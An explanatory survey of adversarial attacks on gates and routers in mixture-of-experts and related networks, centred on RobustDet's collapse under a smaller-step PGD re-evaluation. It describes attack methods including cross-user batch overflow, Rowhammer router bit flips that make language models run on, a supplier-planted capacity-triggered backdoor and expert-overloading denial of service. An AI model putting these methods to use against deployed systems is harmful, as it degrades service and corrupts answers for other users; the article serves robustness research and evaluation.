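# Adversarial attacks on the modules that select or weight a neural network's parameters

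## How a gate chooses a model's parameters, and how it can be attacked

A neural network uses its parameters, which are numbers set during training, to turn an input into an output. An ordinary network applies the same parameters to every input. Other networks hold more parameters than they use at any one time, and a small module called a gate selects or weights the parameters for each input based on that input. The resulting set of parameters is called the input's configuration.

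The best-known design with a gate is the mixture of experts (MoE), in which a gate called a router picks among several sub-networks, the experts. Designers like it because it needs little computation for its size. The open language model Mixtral-8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, but each token (a word or part of a word) uses only 12.9 billion of them, because the router in each layer picks two experts out of eight. Newer models use an even smaller share of their parameters. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-Coder-Next with 512 experts per layer, of which ten run, and 3 billion active parameters out of 80 billion.

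Gates have uses besides saving computation. RobustDet, an object detector from 2022, uses a gate to classify each image as clean or adversarial and set the detector's weights accordingly. Some services use a router to choose among several whole language models.

A gate is usually a small neural network itself, so small, deliberate changes to an input can fool it. This causes misrouting, in which the altered input gets a different configuration from the one the original would have got. The model can then fail even if every expert works well on the inputs it normally receives.

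### Soft gates, hard gates and mixed weights

The simplest gate to write down is the soft one. In the notation of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, a model with E experts computes

F(x) = a₁(x) f₁(x) + a₂(x) f₂(x) + … + a_E(x) f_E(x), or F(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) for short.

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and aᵢ(x) is the weight the gate gives it. The weights are typically non-negative and sum to one. A common gate multiplies the input by a trainable matrix to get one score per expert, then applies a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. All the experts run, and the output varies continuously with the input as long as the experts' outputs do.

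Running all the experts throws away the saving, so large models use hard gating. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper on the sparsely gated mixture-of-experts layer, gives the standard recipe: keep the k highest scores, set the others to minus infinity, and then take the softmax, so that every expert outside the top k gets a weight of exactly zero and need not run. (Implementations differ in the order. Some take the softmax over all the experts first and then keep the top k.)

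Top-k gating makes the model's output discontinuous. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place in the top k, an arbitrarily small change to the input can swap one for the other, and the two may behave differently. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* acknowledges these "theoretically scary discontinuities" and adds that they had not yet caused trouble in practice. That is weak reassurance against an attacker, who searches for inputs that ordinary use rarely produces. *Divided We Fall* (2025) recommends soft gating partly because it avoids the brittle boundaries of hard routing. The argument is reasonable but limited, because a soft gate whose scores change steeply is almost a hard gate, and an attacker can exploit a steep change without a true discontinuity.

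A third kind of gate mixes the experts' weights before applying them. The clearest case is *CondConv* (2019), a design for image networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. A CondConv layer stores n kernels W₁ … Wₙ, and for each input the gate computes a blended kernel

W(x) = α₁(x) W₁ + … + αₙ(x) Wₙ

and convolves once with that. Because convolution is linear in the kernel, the result is the same as running all n convolutions and mixing their outputs, at a fraction of the cost. The equivalence depends on linearity. If each expert were a deeper network with nonlinear steps inside, blending the weights would in general give a different function from blending the outputs.

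The gate in CondConv averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through one fully connected layer, and applies a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The sigmoid treats each kernel separately, so the kernels' weights need not sum to one. Because the gate blends the kernels instead of picking one, an attacker can't make it pick the wrong one but can shift the blend. Nearly every change to the input does this a little, so what matters in practice is how far an attacker can shift it.

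### Perturbations, training against them, and measuring the result

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, computed to make a model err on x + δ. The size of the change is usually limited by a budget ε. For images, the most common limit uses the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). With pixel values from 0 to 255, a typical budget is 8, usually written 8/255. The attacker may want any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, a particular one.

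The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. Let L(x, y) be the model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the true label y. PGD repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) ].

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel. The attack moves each pixel by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value.

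Two papers can both report "PGD at 8/255" but use attacks of different strength, because their step sizes differ. Against CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 units, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget and still change direction. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) instead sets the step size α to the budget ε divided by the number of steps. An attack that starts from the clean image then reaches the edge only if every step goes the same way, and the projection never has any effect.

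To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The networks they tested had no gates, so the result may not apply to gated networks.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Training normally looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

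min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ within ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of examples and updates θ on the attacked versions.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. The public leaderboard RobustBench reports it for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack. An undefended network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The network from Mądry and colleagues gets 87.14% and 44.04%. The best entry gets 93.68% and 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that model first.

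These figures are upper bounds, because a better attack can only lower them. One example on RobustBench is a model that adds a neural ODE block to an older network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, but it fell to 64.20% when evaluators also tried perturbations computed on the older network. Some of the model's apparent robustness came from AutoAttack failing to find perturbations that would have fooled it.

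This is why researchers insist on adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks built after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of it. Carlini and colleagues regard tests against attackers who do not know about the defence as close to worthless. They allow the defender some secrets, but only ones that are easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Randomness generated at the moment of use qualifies if the attacker knows its distribution, so a gate that draws part of the configuration at random is a legitimate defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's language model from instructions hidden in its input, criticises many academic evaluations for still using non-adaptive attacks.

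An attacker with full knowledge of a gated model also knows its gate, but hard gating can hide the gate from gradient-based attacks. If the router keeps only the single best expert and then applies the softmax, that expert's weight is exactly 1 whatever its score was, so the gradient of the loss contains no information about how to change the choice. Ordinary PGD on such a model attacks the selected expert and changes the route only by accident. High robust accuracy might then mean either that the routing is stable or that the attack never targeted it. Applying the softmax before selecting the expert, or keeping more than one expert (k > 1), leaves some gradient. An adaptive attacker would avoid the problem by targeting the router's scores directly.

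### Attacking the gate, the experts, or both

*Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a "two-way attack mode", in which a perturbation can mislead the router into selecting the wrong experts or fool the experts that the router has correctly chosen. To tell these apart, the paper defines three attacks by what the attacker optimises.

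| Attack | Output the attacker tries to spoil | Gate receives | Experts receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Router attack | Σ aᵢ(x + δ) fᵢ(x) | altered input | original input |
| Expert attack | Σ aᵢ(x) fᵢ(x + δ) | original input | altered input |
| Whole-model attack | Σ aᵢ(x + δ) fᵢ(x + δ) | altered input | altered input |

The attacker can target the router or the experts separately only while searching for δ. A deployed model has one input, so the finished perturbation reaches both, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Robust accuracy under a router attack therefore does not measure the gate's robustness alone, because part of the drop in accuracy may come from experts that are sensitive to the same δ.

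A toy model illustrates both points. Its input is a single number x, and it has two experts that ignore x. The first always outputs +1 and the second always outputs −1. The gate gives the first expert the weight sigmoid(10x) and the second the remainder. At x = 0.1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is about +0.46. If an attacker shifts x by −0.2, to −0.1, the weights swap and the output becomes about −0.46. If the model's answer is the sign of its output, this attack flips the answer without changing either expert's output. An expert attack would have no effect on this model, because its experts ignore x.

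The same shift is harmless further out. At x = 1 the first expert has almost all the weight, so moving to 0.8 changes the output by less than 0.001. Inputs are dangerous when the gate is nearly undecided between experts that disagree, which is also where the sensitivity bound of Puigcerver and colleagues is large. If both experts output +1, the attacker gains nothing by shifting the gate, even when using the whole budget.

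If the first expert is changed to output +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, a router attack starting from x = 0.1 still feeds the experts the original 0.1 during its search. With δ = −0.2, it therefore still predicts an output of −0.46. But when the model runs on the perturbed input, both experts receive −0.1 and output −1, so the model outputs −1. It would also output −1 with the gate frozen at its original weights. Someone who saw only the label "router attack" and the final output would blame the gate for a failure that the experts could have produced alone.

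*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different definition of a router attack, which leaves the experts out of the objective. The attack looks for the δ that makes the router's output on x + δ differ most from its output on x. The paper's joint attack adds a term of this type to the loss of the whole model. This definition measures how easily the routing changes, while that of Zhang and colleagues measures whether changing it harms the model's output. The two can disagree. In the toy model with two identical experts, the attack of Wang and colleagues would find a large change in routing, while that of Zhang and colleagues would find nothing worth changing.

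### Ways to reach a gate, and what counts as harm

Most of the research assumes that the attacker influences the gate through the model's input, by altering an image or writing a prompt. White-box attackers know the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, while black-box attackers can only query it. Wang and colleagues test with white-box attacks because a defence that survives them can typically also withstand weaker attackers, but not necessarily vice versa.

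An attacker can also change which experts process a victim's input by sending other inputs in the same batch. Servers process many requests together, and some MoE implementations cap how many tokens each expert accepts from one batch. Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to another expert. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in a small proof of concept that an attacker can fill an expert's quota and so change the model's answer to another user's question. The attacker doesn't alter the victim's input, so a budget ε on changes to that input offers no protection.

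The third route is direct access to the model, which takes quite different forms. Lin and colleagues consider an attacker who shares cloud hardware with the victim. The attacker uses Rowhammer, a technique that can flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, to alter the router. Lin and colleagues first find the experts that are much more active when a language model is about to end its answer than at other times. They then search for router bits that, when flipped, keep those experts out of the top k. The search can use a stored sample of router inputs instead of running the model again for each candidate bit, and it takes about 16 seconds per expert. One successful set of flips affects all later queries.

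In *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is the model's supplier. The supplier trains an early layer of an image classifier to respond to a secret visual trigger and a deeper MoE layer to cancel that response. The model ships with a setting that cuts the experts' capacity, the limit on how many tokens the router can send to each expert, when batches are large. In a security audit on small batches, the cancelling layer works and the trigger succeeds less than 9% of the time. In large batches, tokens over the limit skip that layer, and the trigger succeeds 76–87% of the time. The attack relies on this limit and leaves the cancelling layer's router untouched during training.

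Carlini and colleagues rightly place bit flips and backdoors outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs, so it does not guarantee that a router will be robust when its own weights have changed.

Misrouting is not always harmful, since another expert may do the job just as well. The obvious harm is a wrong answer, but an attacker can also make a gate choose a worse or more expensive configuration while the answer stays acceptable. For example, a router might send an easy question to the most expensive model available. The attack of Lin and colleagues makes the model write longer answers, which would cost more for customers who pay per token. When they disabled the relevant experts by hand, fewer than four on average across four models, outputs grew by an average of 5,912%, and most ran until they hit the token limit.

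An attacker can degrade a model's service without trying to change its answers. Large deployments spread the experts over several processors, which must wait for one another at every layer. In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) send prompts that repeat one token many times, an attack that requires no knowledge of the router's parameters. The router treats near-identical tokens in nearly the same way, so the same few experts get nearly all the work while other processors sit idle. When Mixtral runs on eight processors with one expert on each, two experts share the whole load, and the busiest processor can carry up to four times an even share. Across the models tested on eight-processor clusters, the wait for the first token of a reply grew by 20% to 148%, including for legitimate users whose requests were in the same batch.

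## RobustDet: a discriminator that mixes convolution kernels

Adversarial training, which trains object detectors on attacked images, makes them harder to fool but much worse on ordinary images. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) designed RobustDet to avoid this drop in performance, and describe it in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. RobustDet holds several sets of weights, and its gate, the discriminator, classifies each image as clean or attacked and blends the weights accordingly. Dong and colleagues realised that an attacker could also attack the gate, so they added a training loss to protect it. Their results were far better than those of earlier defences. In 2023 another group reran the main attack with smaller steps, and almost none of the robustness remained.

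### The conflict between clean and attacked images

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names the object. Dong and colleagues worked mainly with the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), an older design that finds all the objects in one pass, and with PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct here if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

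A detector classifies objects and locates them, and an attacker can target either or both tasks. The classification attack runs PGD on the classification loss, and the localisation attack runs it on the localisation loss. The class-wise attack raises both losses and balances them across the object classes in the image. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the classification attack lowers an ordinary SSD's mAP from 77.5 to 1.8.

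Adversarial training makes detectors more robust but greatly reduces their accuracy on clean images. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) proposed an early version for detectors, which later papers call MTD. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, MTD scores 29.1 under the classification attack but only 48.0 on clean images. Three other variants score between 46.7 and 51.9 on clean images. Image classifiers usually lose much less clean accuracy when they are trained this way.

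To find out why, Dong and colleagues took a detector that had already been through adversarial training, trained it for five more steps on one batch of images, and measured how the loss changed on another batch. They repeated this 3,000 times with random batches, according to their supplement. The loss mostly fell when both batches were clean, but mostly rose when one was clean and the other attacked. Training on attacked images raised the loss on clean ones more than the reverse. This is fairly direct evidence that learning from clean images conflicts with learning from attacked ones, at least in this detector.

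Their comparison of gradients is harder to interpret. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on clean images and g₂ the gradient on attacked images. They compute

R = g₁ᵀg₂ / |g₂|²

and argue that in a good robust model the two gradients should be nearly orthogonal, so that R is close to zero. In the adversarially trained SSD they found high values, with some negative ones in the first few layers, and they read both as interference. Only the negative values clearly indicate a conflict. A small training step of length η along −g₂ changes the clean loss by about −η g₁ᵀg₂, so where R is positive, training on attacked images should lower the clean loss too. The experiment with batches is the better argument for separate weights.

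### How the discriminator sets the kernels

RobustDet stores M versions of a convolution kernel, θ₁ … θ_M. Before detection starts, the discriminator reads the image x and outputs M probabilities, π₁ … π_M, which sum to one. The detector then uses the blended kernel

θ(x) = π₁(x) θ₁ + π₂(x) θ₂ + … + π_M(x) θ_M.

Dong and colleagues call this adversarially-aware convolution. Suppose M is 2 and a weight equals 2 in the first kernel and −1 in the second. If the discriminator outputs (0.9, 0.1), the detector uses 1.7 for that weight. If the output is (0.2, 0.8), it uses −0.4. The same probabilities apply to every blended kernel, so a shift in the discriminator's output changes many of the detector's weights at once.

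RobustDet mixes kernels with the same arithmetic as CondConv, but its gate, the discriminator, is much larger. It is a complete image classifier, which Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) identify as a ResNet-18 in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. Training pushes the discriminator's outputs for clean and attacked images apart, and the detection loss then shapes the kernels that each output brings into use. No label ties a particular kernel to clean or attacked images.

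A second version, RobustDet*, adds a module that makes it possible to reconstruct the clean image from the detector's internal features, even when the input has been attacked. On PASCAL VOC, this raised the score under the classification attack from 41.5 to 45.9. On MS-COCO, a harder dataset with more kinds of object, it slightly lowered the scores under PGD. The discussion below concerns the version without this module.

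Dong and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on the discriminator can produce the wrong weights and so the wrong kernel, which they call "a disaster for the model". RobustDet is supposed to change its configuration when someone perturbs the image, whereas in most gated models such a change is the danger. A perfectly stable discriminator would give clean and attacked images the same kernel and so provide no defense. The attacker's best outcome is usually that the discriminator doesn't react, and the detector processes an attacked image with weights that suit clean ones.

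### The triplet loss and its margin

To make the discriminator harder to fool, Dong and colleagues train it on triplets of images. Each triplet has an anchor a, a positive p of the same kind as the anchor (both clean or both attacked) and a negative n of the opposite kind. The positive and the negative are random picks from the same training batch. Writing D for the discriminator, the loss is

L = Σ [ JS(D(a), D(p)) − JS(D(a), D(n)) + γ ]₊

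where the sum runs over the triplets, [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero, and the margin γ is 0.6. A triplet stops contributing once the anchor is farther from the negative than from the positive by at least the margin.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To compute it for P and Q, first average them to get m, and then take

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/mᵢ).

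Take a clean anchor with output (0.9, 0.1), another clean image with output (0.8, 0.2), and an attacked image with output (0.2, 0.8). For the two clean images the average is (0.85, 0.15). The two sums are 0.0109 and 0.0090 in natural logarithms, so the divergence is about 0.010. For the anchor and the attacked image the average is (0.55, 0.45), the sums are 0.293 and 0.258, and the divergence is about 0.275. The loss for this triplet is therefore

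0.010 − 0.275 + 0.6 ≈ 0.33.

This discriminator gives at least 80% to the right side every time, but its loss is still more than half of what it would be if the three outputs were identical. This is because the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in natural logarithms, can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, and reaches that value only when the two distributions don't overlap. A margin of 0.6 therefore requires almost complete separation. If every clean image gets (p, 1 − p) and every attacked image gets (1 − p, p), the loss reaches zero only when p is a little above 0.98.

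The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. In base 2, the ceiling is 1, the loss in the example is 0.22, and p has to reach only about 0.92. The natural logarithm, which requires a higher p, is more likely because Dong and colleagues released their code in PyTorch, where it is the standard logarithm.

### What the original tests covered

On PASCAL VOC, RobustDet scored 75.4 on clean images, 2.1 points below the ordinary SSD. It scored 41.5 under the classification attack, 45.2 under the localisation attack and 42.4 under the class-wise attack. The gains carried over to MS-COCO, where Dong and colleagues report 20.6 under the classification attack against 13.0 for MTD, although the clean score fell by more than on PASCAL VOC, from 42.0 to 36.7. In their supplement, RobustDet scored 26.5 under the classification attack against 8.8 for MTD on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes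 regions and then classifies them, and 32.3 against 18.1 on the newer YOLOX. RobustDet also trained faster, in 18 hours against 44.

Dong and colleagues come closest to testing the gate in their ablation. Without the triplet loss, the score drops from 41.5 to 37.3 under the classification attack and from 42.4 to 37.9 under the class-wise attack. Under the localisation attack, the loss makes almost no difference (45.2 against 44.9). They attribute the drops to the discriminator confusing clean and attacked images more easily, but they don't report its accuracy with or without the loss.

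So with an unprotected discriminator, the model kept about nine-tenths of its robustness under the classification attack. Perhaps the detection loss alone had made the discriminator robust. Or perhaps these attacks put little pressure on the discriminator, in which case an ablation under the same attacks could provide little evidence of how well the triplet loss protects it.

Neither the paper nor the supplement reports an attack on the discriminator alone. All the attacks target the detector's output, so they are whole-model attacks in the classification that Zhang and colleagues use for mixtures of experts. The evaluation script that Dong and colleagues released offers clean images and four attacks, none of which targets the discriminator. An attack through the detection loss can still affect the discriminator, because the gradient runs through it as well as through the detector. But such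 an attack doesn't show how far an attacker could shift the discriminator's output by targeting it directly.

The RobustDet paper also checked that the defence held against attacks other than the one used in training. It tested PGD with 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and ran DAG, an attack made for object detectors, for 150 steps. RobustDet still scored 52.0 under DAG. These checks look reasonable, but they didn't vary the length of each step, which turned out to be the variable that mattered.

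### The same attack with smaller steps

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, re-evaluated several published defences, including RobustDet, which they call AARD. According to them, earlier papers on robust detectors had used PGD with a step α equal to the full budget ε. They tried steps of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and kept ε/4 because it made the attack strongest. For RobustDet, they used the released code and model, kept the budget at 8, and changed only the step, from 8 to 2. The score under the classification attack fell from the published 41.5 to 0.7, compared with 1.3 for the undefended SSD in their comparison.

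The scores below are mAP on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8.

| Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-wise attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended SSD, original evaluation | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| MTD, original evaluation | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 18.2 |
| RobustDet, original evaluation | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| Undefended SSD, re-evaluation | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
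| MTD, re-evaluation | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| RobustDet, re-evaluation | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The MTD rows come from different training runs, so they don't isolate the effect of the step. The two RobustDet rows are a much better comparison, and both have a clean score of 75.4.

An example with a single pixel shows why the step size can matter so much. Suppose the loss is highest when the attacker raises the pixel by 5. With a step of 8, the attack goes from 0 to 8, where the loss rises in the other direction, so it returns to 0. It keeps alternating between the two, and after 20 steps it is back at 0. With a step of 2, it goes through 2 and 4 to 6, then alternates between 4 and 6, staying within 1 of the best value. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that, in practice, PGD with a fixed step often cycles on images where the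 model is robust, and uses this to end the attack early. A cycle proves that this attack will find nothing more, but one with a smaller step still might.

In a real attack all the pixels move together and affect one another, but a large step still severely restricts the search. An attack that starts from the clean image with a step equal to its budget of 8 can only leave a pixel unchanged or move it by the full 8, unless the pixel is too close to black or white to move that far. Adding more steps doesn't make the search any finer, so the robustness that Dong and colleagues found at 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps was weaker evidence than it looked.

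Ordinary adversarial training withstood the finer attack much better than RobustDet. In the re-evaluation by Li and colleagues, three adversarially trained detectors, each with a single set of weights, scored between 19.6 and 21.0 under the classification attack. Their clean scores were about 20 points below that of the undefended SSD. RobustDet had seemed to avoid this drop, but under the finer attack it was about as weak as the undefended SSD.

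Li and colleagues blame the discriminator. They concluded that it worked only on large perturbations, and that several small updates could easily get past it. This is plausible, but their evaluation gives only the detector's scores and no separate figures for the discriminator's outputs. Two different failures would produce the same collapse:

- The discriminator takes the attacked image for a clean one, and the detector uses kernels that never learned to resist an attack.
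- The discriminator reacts correctly, but the kernels it selects learned to resist only the large-step attack.

RobustDet's scores of 0.7, 3.9 and 1.0 fit the first account well. They are close to the undefended SSD's, as one would expect if the detector was running on its clean weights. But they don't rule out the second account, since a kernel that resists only one version of PGD might also score near zero under another. To settle the matter, one could fix the discriminator's output at the value it produces for ordinary attacked images and rerun the small-step attack. If the detector recovered, the gate would be the cause of the failure. This experiment should take little compute with the released model, but neither group reports it.

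It is also unclear what "small" means in this diagnosis. An attack with small steps can still use the whole budget, since four steps of 2 reach it. Figures from another detector suggest that the attack on RobustDet ended up large. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit attacked an ordinary Faster R-CNN on driving scenes with several budgets. The detector scored 30.2 on clean images, 25.4 with a budget of 2, 18.7 with a budget of 4 and 4.2 with a budget of 8. If SSD behaves similarly, it would have scored much more than 0.7 under an attack that had to stay tiny to escape the discriminator. It seems more likely that small steps led to large perturbations of a kind that the discriminator had not learned to recognise.

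### Why the margin did not protect the gate

A triplet loss trains the discriminator only on the images in the triplets. In RobustDet the attacked images came from PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8, aimed at the detector's losses. The training attack probably also used a step equal to the budget, since Dong and colleagues took their attack settings from the earlier papers. If so, its perturbations had a distinctive texture, with most pixels shifted up or down by the full budget. A discriminator can satisfy the margin by recognising that texture. The loss doesn't reward it for recognising perturbations that look different, because none are in the batch. The same limit applies to the closely related contrastive losses that researchers have since used on the routers of vision transformers.

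A larger margin would not have fixed this, because the margin sets how far apart the outputs must be, while the attacker changes the input. Suppose the discriminator computes a score s for each image and outputs sigmoid(s) as the probability of an attack. If clean images have a score of −1 and attacked images a score of +1, the outputs are 0.27 and 0.73, the divergence is about 0.11, and the loss is 0.49. Multiplying every score by 4 changes the outputs to 0.018 and 0.982, which raises the divergence above the margin of 0.6 and reduces the loss to zero. The discriminator is now more confident, but the boundary between clean and attacked images has not moved, so any perturbation that crossed it before still does.

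The design also has a problem that better training data would reduce but not remove. An attacked image differs from its clean original by no more than the perturbation budget, so the discriminator's output has to change almost completely over a distance that the attacker can cover. If the output varies continuously, some images between the two will produce intermediate blends of the kernels. Unless training covered those blends, the detector will then run on kernels that suit neither clean nor attacked images particularly well.

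The defence fails on an image if any perturbation within the budget can break the clean kernels without triggering the discriminator. One response is to limit how much the gate can change. Later classifiers do this by mixing an accurate and a robust model within fixed limits.

Detectors of adversarial examples had a poor record long before RobustDet. Carlini and Wagner published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* in 2017, with the subtitle *Bypassing Ten Detection Methods*. Another paper from that year reported that MagNet, a defence that relies partly on detector networks, was not robust either. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) cites both. The usual way to beat such a system is to include the detector in the attack's objective. For RobustDet, an attacker could maximise

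L_det(x + δ) − λ · JS( D(x + δ), D(x) ).

The first term is the detection loss, which the attacker wants to raise. The second, weighted by λ, penalises any change in the discriminator's output. A successful δ would ruin the detections while the discriminator still treated the image as clean.

Li and colleagues broke RobustDet with attacks whose objective contains no term for the discriminator. They call these attacks adaptive because they use the full gradient of the detector's loss, but a determined opponent would build a stronger one. RobustDet's failure is also a familiar kind. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists inappropriate step sizes among the mistakes that make a defence look stronger than it is, and credits the list to Carlini and Wagner. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) observes that researchers often test new defences with PGD or its single-step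 predecessor, and that adaptive attacks later break these defences.

A gate that works as a detector has one advantage over a detector that rejects suspicious images. After a false alarm, the system still gives an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one. A missed attack is just as bad in both systems, because the image goes to weights with no defence.

### The method after the re-evaluation

Li and colleagues then built robust detectors without a gate. They started with a backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features, already adversarially trained on the large ImageNet dataset. They then adversarially trained the whole detector, using a lower learning rate for the backbone. The best SSD they trained this way scored 57.4 on clean images and 27.7 under the classification attack, well short of what RobustDet had seemed to achieve.

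Their results on Faster R-CNN also bear on the conflict that motivated RobustDet. With an ordinary backbone, adversarial training cut the clean score from 80.4 to 58.5. With the robust backbone, the clean score fell only to 69.7, and the score under attack rose from 19.0 to 32.2. About half of the apparent conflict in that detector came from the starting backbone, and a single set of weights could avoid it. On SSD, the new backbone helped much less with clean images, so there is still a case for separate weights, provided the gate works.

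Dong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the re-evaluation, and the description that accompanies their released code doesn't mention it. Work from 2026 mostly ignores it too. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustDet as a relative of adversarial training that reduces the conflict between clean and attacked features. It cautions that defences with specialised components, such as RobustDet's convolutions, may transfer poorly to new attacks. Its reference list includes the paper by Li and colleagues, but its main text doesn't report that RobustDet's robustness had collapsed.

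Chen, Monteuuis and Petit repeat the favourable comparison with earlier defences and don't cite the re-evaluation, but they did rebuild the method on Faster R-CNN and test it on driving scenes, using PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 16. The attack reduced the ordinary detector's score from 30.2 to 0.18 and the rebuilt detector's from 19.8 to 6.2. The rebuilt detector kept some robustness, but its clean score was a third lower than the ordinary detector's, which is much more like ordinary adversarial training than like the published RobustDet. They think better tuning could improve both of its scores. They don't give the step size, so it is hard to know whether a finer attack would reduce the 6.2 further.

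Their own defence compares the outputs of two separate vision models and raises an alarm when they disagree. Unlike RobustDet, it was tested against an attack whose objective included a term for evading the alarm. Images from that attack had an agreement score of 0.52, compared with 0.34 for an attack that simply fooled both models and 0.91 for clean images. At the strongest setting they report, the alarm still separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.95 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

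Lébé and colleagues constrain most of the detector's layers so that a small change in the input can produce only a limited change in the features and class scores. The limit applies whatever attack caused the change, so the detector doesn't need to recognise attacks. Under a classification attack, their constrained SSD scores 16.6, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary SSD, though the attack has a different kind of budget from the one in the RobustDet tests. On clean images, the constrained SSD scores 56.6, compared with 78.7 for the ordinary one.

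## Vision transformers whose routing changes while accuracy holds

An attack can change a gate's choice without harming the model. Puigcerver and colleagues attacked an image classifier whose router sends each small patch of an image to 2 of 32 experts. The attack sent many patches to different experts, but the classifier still made fewer errors than a similar network without a router. They attribute this to experts behaving alike on inputs where the router gives them similar scores. Later work supports this explanation for some layers and models, but not all.

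### Attacks on V-MoE

*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2021) introduced the classifier, V-MoE, a vision transformer that cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In each layer, an ordinary vision transformer passes every token through the same small feedforward network. V-MoE-B/32, the version used in the attack study, replaces that network in every other layer with 32 experts and a router. An image of 384 by 384 pixels gives 144 patches, and six of the twelve layers have a router, so each image involves 864 routing choices.

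Puigcerver and colleagues compared it with two vision transformers that have no router. A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations.

| Model | Parameters in use | All parameters | GFLOPs per image | ImageNet error, clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | 102 million | 102 million | 8.9 | 19.3% |
| V-MoE-B/32 | 131 million | 981 million | 12.4 | 17.8% |
| ViT-B++/32 | 194 million | 194 million | 17.9 | 17.2% |

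Under PGD with 40 steps, V-MoE had a lower error than ViT-B/32 over a wide range of perturbation budgets. Only ViT-B++/32, which needs much more computation, roughly matched it. The paper describes V-MoE and ViT-B/32 as needing the same amount of computation, but V-MoE needs 39% more. V-MoE also has a lower error on clean images, so part of its lead under attack may not come from greater robustness.

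To measure misrouting, Puigcerver and colleagues compared the experts each token used before and after the attack. For each token, they divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. They then averaged this overlap over all tokens and subtracted the average from one. Suppose a token goes to experts 3 and 17 on the clean image and to experts 3 and 8 on the attacked one. One expert is in both sets and three are in at least one, so the overlap is 1/3 and the change is 2/3. With two experts per token, the change for one token can only be 0, 2/3 or 1.

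In the first MoE layer, the average change peaked near 0.2 under PGD, meaning that between 20% and 30% of the tokens changed at least one expert. Puigcerver and colleagues then ran 100 steps of AutoPGD, a stronger attack that chooses its own step sizes. The peak rose to around 0.5, with between 50% and 75% of the tokens changing at least one expert.

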